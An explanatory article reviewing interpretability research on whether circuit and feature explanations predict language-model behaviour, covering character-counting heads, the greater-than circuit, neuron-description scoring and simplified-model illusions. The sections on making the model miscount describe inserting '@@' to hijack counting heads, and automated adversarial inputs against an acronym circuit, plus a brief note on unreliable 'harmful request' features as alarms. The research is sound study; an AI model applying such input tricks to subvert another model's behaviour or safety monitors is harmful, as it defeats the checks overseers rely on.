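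Newlines are the reference points for counting. For the first few tokens of a line, a counting head attends to the preceding newline. After that, its attention spreads over recent tokens. This pattern gives a rough character count, at about four characters per token. Suppose a head attends to the newline for 5 tokens and then spreads its attention over at most 10. Full attention to the newline indicates about 5 × 4 = 20 characters, and no attention to it indicates at least 15 × 4 = 60. The head then adjusts the estimate according to whether the tokens it attends to are longer or shorter than average. The outputs of several heads with different ranges add up to a more precise count.

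Gurnee and colleagues also used the geometry to predict, correctly, that the model must have more than the one head they had found that compares the current count with the line width. That head's output is nearly the same with 5 characters remaining as with 17, so it is not enough on its own to determine whether a word fits. They then found further heads that respond at different distances from the end of the line.

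### Making the model miscount

If a head finds its reference point in the wrong place, its count should be wrong, but the description of the mechanism doesn't identify any text that would cause this. Gurnee and colleagues found a candidate by examining the counting heads on a wider range of data. Some heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one attended instead to "@@". Git, a tool that tracks changes to files, puts these characters around the line numbers of each change in its output. In such text it makes sense to start counting after the marker.

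They then inserted "@@" into the prompt about aluminum, where it has no meaning, while keeping the line length the same. The heads attended to "@@" as well as to the newline, and the model no longer predicted the line break as it had before.

The counting algorithm was less important to this attack than the bracket algorithm was to the bracket attacks. Knowing which heads count characters told the researchers where to look, but they needed examples from real files to find the string. They had therefore already observed the attention to "@@" in git output. Their new predictions were that it would also occur in ordinary prose and would disrupt the line break there.

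As a comparison, they inserted 180 different pairs of characters at the same two places in the prompt. Without any insertion, the model gave the newline a probability of 0.79. Most pairs reduced this only moderately, and the newline usually remained the top prediction. It made no clear difference whether the two characters were the same. A few pairs had large effects, and most of these looked like code or delimiters, including "@@", "||", ">>", "}}" and a double backtick. Pairs that drew more attention away from the newline generally disrupted the prediction more.

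These results give a rough estimate of how surprising it was that "@@" worked. Gurnee and colleagues list seven pairs with large effects, or about 4% of the 180. If "@@" had a 90% chance of a large effect under their explanation and a 4% chance otherwise, its success would favour their explanation by a likelihood ratio of about 23. But the same pairs might have worked because code-like symbols make the model treat the text as code, where lines often end for reasons other than width. If half of all code-like pairs would disrupt the newline for that reason, the ratio would drop to 1.8.

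The link with attention favours the counting explanation, but it is only a correlation. A stronger test would be to leave "@@" in the prompt, hold the counting heads to their original attention pattern and check whether the model predicts the newline again.

A second experiment gives stronger evidence against the rival explanation that code-like symbols cause general confusion. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model directly which of two lines was shorter. Inserting "@@" into one line could make the model judge that line shorter, whichever order the options came in. When the text after "@@" was longer than the other line, the model chose the other line instead. The model therefore behaved as if the line began at "@@". General confusion would not make its answer depend on the length of the text after "@@".

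Varying the marker's position would allow another test. Inserting "@@" in the current line should make the model undercount the characters and overestimate the room left. Inserting it in an earlier line should make the model underestimate the allowed width. An explanation based only on the string's resemblance to code gives no reason to expect different mistakes in the two places.

### Line breaks in open models

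Outsiders cannot inspect Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights, so other researchers have looked for the same mechanism in models with public weights. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) used 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. The table shows the share of line breaks each model family predicted correctly.

| Models | Correct line breaks |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, four sizes | 12.3% to 19.7% |
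| Pythia, 410 million parameters | 63.8% |
| Gemma 2 | 71.1% to 78.1% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters and larger | 60.7% to 67.8% |

The largest GPT-2 model did far worse than the smaller Pythia model, so T-Tech suggests that training data matter more than size. T-Tech also tried to read the number of characters since the last newline from each model's activity, which worked well for Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B and poorly for GPT-2. The layers where this worked best were usually somewhat later than in Claude 3.5 Haiku. These results show where the models contain information about the count, but not whether they use it.

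*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, uses a representation of character count when breaking lines. The model's average activity for successive counts traces a shape like a helix. Removing the three directions that contain the helix sharply increased line-breaking errors, whereas removing three random directions had little or no effect.

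Todd and colleagues also tested whether a clearer count would improve the model. Llama's line breaks missed the right width by 13.5 characters on average. When they fine-tuned the model to bring the count closer to an ideal helix, without training it on line breaks, the error fell to 7.3. Copying the sharpened count into the original model lowered the error only to 12.9, which suggests that the blurred count was not the main cause of the errors.

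Todd and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning had useful effects outside the helix. So the count is necessary for good line breaks, but correcting its imprecision alone fixes few of the mistakes. They found the same pattern when they asked the model questions such as which month comes four months after June. Fine-tuning the relevant number representations raised accuracy from 36.3% to 73.3%, but copying only the improved representations into the original model raised it to just 37.3%.

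Language models also compare a current position with a target length in other tasks. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, asked the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write sentences with a set number of words. The combined activity of three heads in layer 18 increased as the sentence approached its target length. The researchers found that these heads compare positions and lengths using the same geometry as the heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

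Dunefsky and colleagues then gave the model prompts with several random strings of equal length, each enclosed in backticks. The model stored the length at the closing backtick. When they replaced the activity at the closing backticks of two long strings with activity from prompts with shorter strings, the model predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length. The original strings had 30, 40 or 50 characters and the shorter ones had 10 to 24, so the model's output shifted by a large amount in the expected direction.

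These studies replicated the counting mechanism but did not focus on the "@@" attack, for which the evidence comes mainly from one closed model. Testing the attack on open models would be simple. It should have little effect on GPT-2, which rarely predicts the line breaks anyway. Gemma 2 and Llama are better candidates, but they would be vulnerable to this string only if their counting heads had also learned to treat it as a starting point.

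### When the greater-than circuit misfires

Some failures happen when a circuit works normally but in the wrong situation. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next two digits should be greater than 32. They found that attention heads in GPT-2 small carry the "32" to the end of the sentence and the last four feed-forward sublayers favour larger numbers. They scored the model by adding up the probabilities of all larger years and subtracting those of the other years. The full model scored 81.7%. The circuit scored 72.7% when the rest of the model received inputs with the starting year changed to "01".

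As described, the circuit has no component that checks whether a larger number is appropriate, so it should give the wrong answer when a prompt activates it but calls for an earlier year. Hanna and colleagues found two such cases. They also found one in which the circuit would have helped but the model did not use it.

| Prompt | Right continuation | What GPT-2 small favoured | Greater-than circuit in use? |
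|---|---|---|---|
| "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | Above 32 | Above 32 | Yes |
| "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17" | Below 32 | Above 32 | Yes |
| "The war lasted from the year 732 BC to the year 7" | Below 32 | Above 32 | Yes |
| "1732 is smaller than 17" | Above 32 | Exactly 32 | No |

The wrong answers alone would be weak evidence for the circuit, because someone who suspected that a small model makes little use of words such as "ended" or "BC" could have predicted them without looking inside it. GPT-2 also tends by default to predict a year later than the last one. It mostly did so after short lists of random years, although this preference disappeared by the time a list had 20 items.

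Hanna and colleagues found that the original circuit reproduced over 90% of the model's behaviour on both misleading prompts, and that disrupting parts of it improved the answers. This is good evidence that the circuit caused the mistakes, because disrupting it should not have moved the model towards the right years if other components had been responsible.

The correct answer to the last prompt in the table is a larger number, but the model used a different set of heads and feed-forward sublayers and repeated the year. The explanation describes what the circuit does once it is active, but not which prompts activate it, so one cannot use it to predict whether a new sentence will produce a correct answer, a misfire or a failure to use the circuit.

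For rising lists such as "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 1732, 17", the algorithm correctly predicted that GPT-2 would favour larger numbers, but the original circuit recovered only 67.8% of the model's performance. Adding one feed-forward sublayer and two attention heads missing from that circuit raised this to 90.3%.

### Finding the attack first

Researchers can also find a failure by automated search and then use a circuit to explain it. *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (2024) identified the components that GPT-2 small uses to form three-letter acronyms, such as "CEO" from "Chief Executive Officer". *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) used the same task to demonstrate a three-stage method: find the circuit, generate adversarial examples automatically, then use them to locate the components that produce the mistakes.

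This can show where a known failure happens, which helps anyone trying to repair it. It is weaker evidence that the explanation predicts behaviour, because the difficult examples came from the search rather than the explanation. To make a prediction, researchers would have to state what makes the affected components fail and test that claim on new words. The search may also produce unnatural text. The paper leaves finding meaningful adversarial words of more than one token to future work, so a weakness found this way may be rare in the acronyms people write.

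## Whether feature descriptions predict activity on new text

The accounts of brackets and line breaks describe several parts working together, but most published explanations of larger language models are much smaller, often a phrase such as "days of the week" for one neuron or one sparse autoencoder feature. Such a phrase implies which text should activate the unit, but little about what the model will write. Researchers can therefore test it by giving a reader only the phrase and some new text, asking where the unit will be active, and comparing the answers with the real activity. The reader is usually another language model, because there are far too many units for people to check.

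### Simulating a neuron

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, did this for 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of university seminar notes, describe the procedure:

1. Run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 pieces of text and keep the 20 that activate the neuron most.
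2. Show GPT-4 these texts with the neuron's activity on each token, and ask for a short description.
3. Give GPT-4 only the description and some text for evaluation, and ask it to predict the neuron's activity token by token. This step is called simulation.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and real activity. This is the neuron's score.

Suppose the description is "years" and the evaluation text contains these five tokens (the numbers are invented):

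| | In | spring | of | 1959 | , |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activity | 0 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Predicted activity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The correlation is 0.97, even though the prediction missed one of the two active tokens. Large values dominate a correlation, so a description can score very well by predicting only a neuron's strongest activity.

Most descriptions scored badly, with an average of 0.147 in layer 10. OpenAI reported that more than 1,000 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, but warned that even these might fail on unfamiliar kinds of text, because they describe a correlation and not the mechanism behind it. Bills and colleagues also looked for combinations of neurons that were easier to describe, and reached an average of 0.718 in the same layer. They found those combinations by adjusting them to raise the score, so the 0.718 average partly reflects how well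 the adjustment worked.

Correlation also leaves open whether the errors matter to the model. Bills and colleagues proposed a second score for that, which replaces the neuron's real activity with the simulated activity and measures how far the model's output moves:

ablation score = 1 − (output change with simulated activity / output change with average activity)

The score is 1 if replacing the real activations with the simulated values leaves the model's output unchanged, and 0 if the simulated values do no better than mean ablation. This is closer to a test of behaviour than correlation is, but it takes a lot of compute, so the researchers mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

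### Why the strongest examples flatter a description

A description can fail by being too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" covers all the active cases, but also many inactive ones. The description "stop after don't" covers only active cases but misses some. Two standard measures separate these errors:

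precision = texts that fit the description and activate the unit / texts that fit the description

recall = texts that fit the description and activate the unit / texts that activate the unit

The broad description has low precision and the narrow one has low recall. A test on the texts that activate a unit most can reveal low recall but can hardly reveal low precision, because it includes no texts that fit the description but leave the unit inactive. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) makes the same criticism of human ratings of neurons in vision networks.

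Adding random text to a test can fail to expose a description that is too broad. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, point out that each GPT-4 score was based on ten texts, five with the neuron's strongest activity and five random. They imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the description "the years 2000 and 2001". If the test sentences mention the two years equally often, the description's precision is 0.5. But if 1% of ordinary texts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random texts does is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 5%, so the description would get a perfect score about 95% of the time.

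### Asking which texts activate a feature

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, replaced simulation with simpler yes-or-no questions. In detection scoring, a language model reads a description and several short texts, then decides which texts activate the feature, without having to find the active token. In fuzzing, the model sees texts with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. A description that identifies common tokens but not the contexts in which they activate the feature can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

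These tests cost at most a fifth as much as the cheapest form of simulation, so researchers can include weaker activity. Paulo and colleagues used more than 500 sparse autoencoder features, with 100 active and 100 inactive texts for each. They took ten of the active texts from each tenth of the feature's range of activity. Descriptions written from only the strongest examples were better at rejecting inactive text than those written from a wider sample, but their accuracy fell more steeply on weakly active text. The wider sample sometimes led to descriptions that were too broad to be useful.

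People also rated how well 81 descriptions matched a total of 700 texts. Rank correlations with these ratings were 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Fuzzing and detection take less compute than simulation, yet they agree with the human ratings about as well or better. However, people who see only text on which a feature is active can also overlook a description's low precision.

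A good detection score does not show that a description reliably predicts activity on ordinary text, because the test contains equal numbers of active and inactive examples. Paulo and colleagues put active contexts at less than 0.01% of the relevant total for each feature. Suppose a feature is active in exactly 1 text in 10,000, and a reader with the description recognises 90% of active texts but also wrongly selects 2% of inactive ones. The reader would be 94% accurate on the balanced test. In a million ordinary texts, the same reader would find 90 of the 100 active ones and wrongly select about 20,000 inactive ones, so only about 1 in 220 predictions of activity would be right.

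Harder inactive examples would expose some of this. Random texts rarely contain the word "stop", so they hardly test whether a feature is active on all uses of "stop" or only on those after "don't". Paulo and colleagues say the choice of inactive examples needs more work. Scores also depend on how researchers set up the test. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variance in description scores to choices in the pipeline, so comparing scores from different papers calls for caution.

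### One neuron, several apparent meanings

Ordinary text also differs from one source to another, and a description that fits one source can fail on the next. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found this in BERT, a 2018 language model from Google that turns sentences into vectors. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the model and looked at the ten that most activated each neuron in its final layer. For neuron 221, the results included:

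| Collection | Sentences that activated neuron 221 most |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | Questions about the meaning of songs |
| Wikipedia passages for question answering | Historical statements that begin with a date |
| Online novels | Characters taking an object out of a pocket, coat or case |

Someone who had seen only the Quora questions would have had a clear and wrong idea of what to expect from Wikipedia.

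Bolukbasi and colleagues then studied 25 randomly chosen neurons. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set of ten sentences, without knowing whether the set contained the most activating sentences or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern for 80% of the neurons, compared with 14% of the random sets. But they also both found one for 82% of random directions in BERT's activity, which there was no reason to think were meaningful. Across the four collections, each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns.

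They traced the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to come from the same cluster and have something in common. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region, so the cluster furthest along a given direction differs between collections. The annotators also contributed, since some saw patterns much more readily than others.

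Some patterns did hold across collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted each collection's sentences into five groups by how active a neuron was, then checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from group to group. It did for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs within a single collection, and for 1.9% in all four. That 1.9% is small but far above chance, so BERT has some directions whose meaning is stable across sources. The test used one vector for each whole sentence, and the illusion might be weaker for features that researchers read token by token.

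### Writing sentences to test a description

Huang and colleagues tested the GPT-4 descriptions of 300 neurons, sampled from those whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each description and put them into sentences. To measure recall, they searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron, then had GPT-3.5 judge whether those words fitted.

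Average precision was 0.64 and average recall 0.50, so on average neurons stayed inactive on about a third of the text that fitted their descriptions, and half of the text that activated them did not fit. A neuron described as responding to reflexive pronouns was active on "themselves" in one sentence and inactive on "herself" in another. One described as responding to days of the week was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday".

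The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.56. Descriptions paired with random neurons scored zero, so the correctly paired ones did contain information. But among these 300 neurons, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the original GPT-4 score. That is partly because every neuron in the sample had a high GPT-4 score, and correlations shrink when one variable has a narrow range. The result shows that, above 0.8, a higher GPT-4 score didn't help predict which descriptions would hold up on new sentences, but it doesn't show that high-scoring descriptions are no better than low-scoring ones. The test was also strict, because any activity above zero counted as active.

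When neurons were combined, choosing them by their descriptions worked only slightly better than choosing them at random. A simple classifier trained on the 16 neurons whose descriptions were most similar to the description being tested raised F1 to 0.73, while one trained on 16 random neurons reached 0.69.

Huang and colleagues also checked whether the neurons affect the model's output in the way their descriptions suggest. If a group of neurons represents years, copying its activity from "The year after 2000 is" into "The year after 2023 is" should make the model answer 2001. They tried tasks of this kind for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations. Neurons chosen by the GPT-4 score changed the answer about as often as randomly chosen ones, except for numbers, where they did somewhat better. Neurons chosen because their activity tracked the relevant words did much better in every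 case. So the model uses some neurons for these concepts, but the descriptions did not reliably identify them. No single neuron was enough to change the answer in any of the tasks.

Vague wording is part of the problem. More than 30% of the descriptions contain the phrase "related to", and it is unclear whether, for example, "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers pasta. Readers can't derive a definite prediction from a description if they have to guess what it means, and a researcher can always reinterpret it after seeing the result. Huang and colleagues suggest using a programming language instead. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) moves towards this by describing features in a structured language.

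### When the feature misses, not the description

A prediction about a sparse autoencoder feature may fail either because the description is wrong or because the feature is active on only some of the text containing the concept it seems to represent. One known cause of the second problem is that a specific feature, such as one for algebra, can activate in place of a more general one, such as one for mathematics.

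In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) separated the two causes by leaving out the description. They showed GPT-4.1-mini 15 texts that activated a feature and asked it to write ten similar ones. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. In early trials, adding an automatically written description to the request made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

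The main test covered 2,061 features from a sparse autoencoder with about a million features, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B. Most did well, but of the 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a standard interpretability test, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. Chance could account for some of the 82, because each feature was tested on only ten texts. A feature that is active on 80% of similar texts would still score 0.5 or less about 3% of the time, though it would almost never score 0.2 or less.

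The failures seem to be due mostly to the features rather than to the new texts being bad imitations. People compared 62 texts that had failed to activate a feature with examples that did activate it, without knowing which kind of text they were judging. They rated 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of texts that had activated the feature.

Only about 6% of well-scored features had this problem, but the sample favoured features that are easy to test. Tian and colleagues excluded rare features and those that depend on long contexts, which removed 79% of the features in the largest autoencoders. Among the rest, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in autoencoders with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. Larger autoencoders offer more specific features, but an inactive feature in one is weaker evidence that its concept is absent,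 which matters if a "harmful request" feature is used as an alarm.

In one evaluation, *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives a language model the description and asks for varied sentences that should strongly activate the feature. Testing the same feature with sentences written from the examples as well would show where a failure comes from. If only the sentences written from the examples activate the feature, the description is wrong. If neither set does, the feature itself is unreliable.

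### From features to the model's answers

All of these tests concern activity inside the model. To predict an answer, researchers also need to know how a feature affects later features. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues introduced a way to estimate this using a replacement model, in which interpretable features replace the feed-forward sublayers. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of how the features active on one prompt influence each other and the output.

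Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model in the line-break experiments. They labelled the features, then changed them in the original model and checked whether its answers changed as the graphs implied.

| Change to the features | Prompts tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | One prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas | "Sacramento" instead of "Austin" |
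| Replace "antonym" with "synonym", using features from an English prompt | Requests for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese | A synonym in the right language |
| Replace "6 + 9" with "9 + 9" | A journal citation that ends with a year | 1998 instead of 1995 |
| Add "rabbit" or "green" at the end of a poem's first line | A random sample of 25 poems | The second line ended with the added word in 70% of cases |
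| Add "known answer" | Questions about two people the model did not recognise | An invented answer instead of an apology |

The poems are the best evidence that an explanation held on prompts other than the one that suggested it. Lindsey and colleagues had concluded from a couplet rhyming "rabbit" with "grab it" that the model picks a rhyming word before it starts the second line. Adding a word's feature at other positions in the original poem had no effect on the final word, which is evidence against the less interesting explanation that adding the feature anywhere makes the model more likely to write that word. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, so the model may not always plan, or their method may miss some plans.

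Lindsey and colleagues identified a feature in the sum 36 + 59 that represents adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. By looking at examples, they found that it was also active in tables, astronomical records and academic references. In one reference, the model appeared to add the journal's volume number, 36, to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 + 9 should therefore change the last digit of the year from 5 to 8, and it did. This prediction was unusually exact, but it was tested on a single citation. Nobody had predicted that the feature would be active in references, and the "@@" marker in the line-break study was also found by looking at examples.

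Nearly all of these predictions concern what happens when someone changes the model's internal activity. Predicting its answer to an unaltered prompt is harder, and the closest attempt concerns invented facts. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for "can't answer" appear to be active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised and said it didn't know. Lindsey and colleagues therefore expected the "can't answer" features to be weaker or inactive for Michael Jordan, and they were.

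The same account suggests that the model should make things up when it recognises a name but doesn't know the fact in question. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. The "known answer" features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough produced a refusal. This fits the account, but it is one example, and Lindsey and colleagues used the account to explain the mistake, not to predict it. To test the account properly, researchers would need to measure these features for a few hundred names, predict which questions will get invented answers, and only then look at the answers.

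One prediction in this study failed, because activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Michael Jordan. Many of the successful changes also required activating features much more strongly than normal, which suggests that the graphs capture only part of the mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose to present successes. The table therefore shows that descriptions of features can lead to correct predictions about a large model's output, but it doesn't show how often they do.

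### Agents that write and test explanations

Designing such experiments takes a lot of skilled work, so researchers have begun to give this work to AI agents. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 84 circuits with 163 annotated components. The circuits come from small transformers trained to follow known programs, such as one that computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x", so the right explanation is available for comparison. Khan and colleagues left out the name task because agents could recite the published answer.

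An agent receives the circuit and a few examples of inputs and outputs. For each component, it observes the activity, proposes a hypothesis, and tests it by writing and running code that intervenes on the model. If the test refutes the hypothesis, the agent tries again, up to three times. Finally, it assigns the component to one of five types and describes the component's role and the task of the whole circuit.

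| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component type correct | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of role descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Task correct | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code ran without error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |
| Soundness of test plans (0 to 2) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

The component types are easier to guess than they seem, because always choosing the most common one would be right 44% of the time. The role descriptions are more informative, and the best agent averaged only 0.59 on them. Two language models graded each description, and the lower grade counted. Their grades agreed well with human judges' grades.

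Validating the hypotheses was the main obstacle. On a subset of 17 components, people judged that the hypotheses of the three strongest models almost always followed from what the agents had observed. But some plans tested only part of the hypothesis, and some sound plans produced no evidence because the code failed. GPT-5.4 wrote the best plans but had the least reliable code, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the most reliable code but the weakest plans. Newer models write better code, so code failures are probably less common now, but better code doesn't help if the test can't distinguish the hypothesis from its rivals.

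Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, without prescribing any steps. It intervened on the model in only 15 cases, relied on observation alone in 12, and worked out the task from the examples without loading the model in 4. It still identified the task as often as the structured agent did (77% of the time). A correct description of what a circuit computes is therefore weak evidence that the agent has found out how the circuit computes it.

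Results on the benchmark also did not predict results on a naturally trained model. Khan and colleagues gave three of the agents a ten-component circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. Human judges rated 8 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's descriptions correct, 6 of GPT-5.4's and 1 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, although Gemini had written the best explanations on the benchmark. Gemini often assumed that a component caused the answer because the component's activity was correlated with the answer.

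The benchmark grades explanations by comparing their wording with the known program. The program also gives the right output for any valid input, so a more direct test would be possible. A second agent could receive only the explanation and predict what the transformer will output on new inputs, or how the output will change when an experimenter disables one component. A judge who knows the answer might give a vague explanation partial credit, but it would do little to help an agent predict the output.

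## Searching for inputs where a circuit and its model disagree

Researchers can run a circuit or a simplified copy of a model beside the original on thousands of inputs and look for disagreements, instead of relying on verbal explanations. They don't need to guess in advance which inputs the explanation might get wrong, so the search can reveal failures that nobody would have thought to test for.

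### Simplified models of bracket matching

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer to close brackets. The training texts contained 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. The first head estimates the nesting depth at each position, and the second uses that estimate to find the most recent unclosed bracket. Opening and closing brackets push the depth estimate in opposite directions, whereas the description of the sparse model that Gao and colleagues studied includes no step for closing brackets.

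The researchers simplified the second head in three ways. In the first, they kept only the few directions along which the head's queries and keys, which are lists of 32 numbers, vary most on 1,000 training texts. In the second, they sorted the queries and keys into clusters and replaced each one with the centre of its cluster. In the third, called one-hot attention, they gave all of the head's attention to the best-matching position, which doesn't depend on any sample of text.

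The simplified model with only four dimensions left made the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time on texts whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training. On new patterns, it often disagreed with the original, which was still almost always right. A version with eight dimensions did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. Someone who studied only these simplified models would have underestimated how well the original performs on new text.

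One-hot attention had the opposite problem. It matched the original closely on every test set except the one with deeper nesting than in training, where the original was about 75% accurate and the one-hot version did slightly better. Suppose the original gives 40% of its attention to the correct bracket, a "(", and 30% to each of two "[" brackets. The two "[" brackets together outweigh the "(", so the model wrongly predicts "]". One-hot attention keeps only the largest share, so it correctly predicts ")". A simplified model that outperforms the original is particularly misleading for anyone looking for failures, because it succeeds on inputs where the original fails. The isolated name circuit also outperformed GPT-2 on prompts that repeated both names, although S2 Hacking explains much of that.

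### How a small loss of variance can matter

A direction with little variance can determine which of two positions with similar scores receives more attention, because attention depends on the differences between scores. Researchers often discard such directions and keep those with the most variance, which seem to contain most of the information.

Suppose each key has two coordinates. The first is 10 at even depths and −10 at odd depths. The second is 1 or −1 and distinguishes depth 4 from depth 6. If both values of each coordinate are equally common, the variances are 100 and 1, so the first coordinate accounts for 99% of the total variance. A head's query for a bracket at depth 4 is (10, 1). The head multiplies matching coordinates of the query and each key, adds the products to get a score, and turns the scores into attention with the softmax.

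| Open bracket | Key | Score with both coordinates | Attention | Score with the first only | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 4 (right) | (10, 1) | 101 | 88% | 100 | 50% |
| Depth 5 | (−10, 1) | −99 | 0% | −100 | 0% |
| Depth 6 | (10, −1) | 99 | 12% | 100 | 50% |

If familiar texts rarely contain competing brackets at depths 4 and 6, dropping the second coordinate hardly ever changes the answer. The simplified model then looks faithful until someone tests it on a text with competing brackets at both depths.

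The numbers are invented, but the trained models had a similar structure. One of the strongest directions encoded whether the depth was odd or even. When the simplified models attended to the wrong position on new bracket patterns, that position was usually an even number of places from the right one. The simplified models had kept whether the depth was odd or even but lost some of the finer information about it.

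On new inputs, a model may also use directions that hardly varied on the familiar ones. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the original model may represent depths beyond 10 partly in such directions. Including deeper texts when choosing the directions might help, but not necessarily with features that are weak on all inputs. The researchers cite evidence that a feature's strength depends partly on how common it is in training and how hard it is to compute.

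Another experiment used models that turn simple instructions into sequences of commands. The simplified versions were as faithful on new combinations with the verb "jump" as on familiar instructions. Earlier work had found that models which handle this test well represent "jump" much like other verbs, so directions chosen on the other verbs should also cover it. The simplified versions were slightly but consistently less faithful on instructions that required longer outputs than those in training.

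### From Java to other programming languages

Friedman and colleagues also trained larger models to predict the next character in Java functions, then tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. They simplified one attention head at a time and counted how often the prediction stayed the same, using only characters that the original model had predicted correctly. On average, the simplified models matched the original less often on the new languages than on Java.

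The gap was largest when the model had to repeat a word from earlier in the function, such as a variable name. Reducing one head from 64 dimensions to 16 lowered agreement on these words to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in the other languages. This head appears to be an induction head, the kind that continues repeated text. The gap was smaller for spaces and for Java's reserved words, perhaps because the model can often predict them from nearby characters alone. An average over all characters would therefore have hidden much of the gap on repeated words.

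Deeper nesting caused a gap in the artificial bracket texts but no visible gap in Java. In code that people write, the surrounding text often suggests which bracket comes next, so the model may not need a precise depth estimate. The effect of a shift therefore depends on whether the model needs the discarded information to handle it, which a description such as "deeper nesting" doesn't show.

### A million comparisons for each circuit

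The simplified models kept every component and altered one head. To test complete circuits, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso searched for the inputs on which three published circuits did worst: the name circuit, the greater-than circuit and a docstring circuit from a four-layer transformer. A docstring is a description inside a Python function. In this task, it describes the function's parameters one at a time, and the model has to name the next one.

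For each circuit, they drew 1,000 prompts and 1,000 donor prompts to supply the replacement activity, then measured the KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's for all million combinations. They also tested a million pairs with matched donors, which differ from the prompt only in ways that the original circuit tests allowed. In the name task, for example, a matched donor has the same place and object as the prompt but different names.

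| Circuit | Mean, any donor | Maximum, any donor | Mean, matched donor | Maximum, matched donor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Docstrings | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

If the model gives a word a probability of 100%, a divergence of 0.59 means that the circuit gives that word 55%, and a divergence of 5.15 means that the circuit gives it 0.6%.

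The greater-than circuit did best. With any donor allowed, its top answer matched the model's even in its ten worst cases. These cases were also predictable. A war that starts in 1694 can end only in 95 to 99 if the century stays the same, but the donors always start in year 01, which allows almost any ending. The donor's activity therefore shifts the circuit's output towards a much wider range of years.

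Some of the figures for unmatched donors are inconsistent, however. In two of the ten worst name cases, the circuit's top answer was the correct name and the model was nearly certain of it, but the reported divergences were 13.50 and 13.35. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so the circuit's top choice must have a probability of at least 1 in 50,257. If the model is certain of that same token, the divergence can't exceed about 10.8. The top answers came from a separate run, which may have differed in some way. The largest values should be recomputed before anyone relies on them. The results for matched donors don't have this conflict.

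### How many samples a worst-case claim needs

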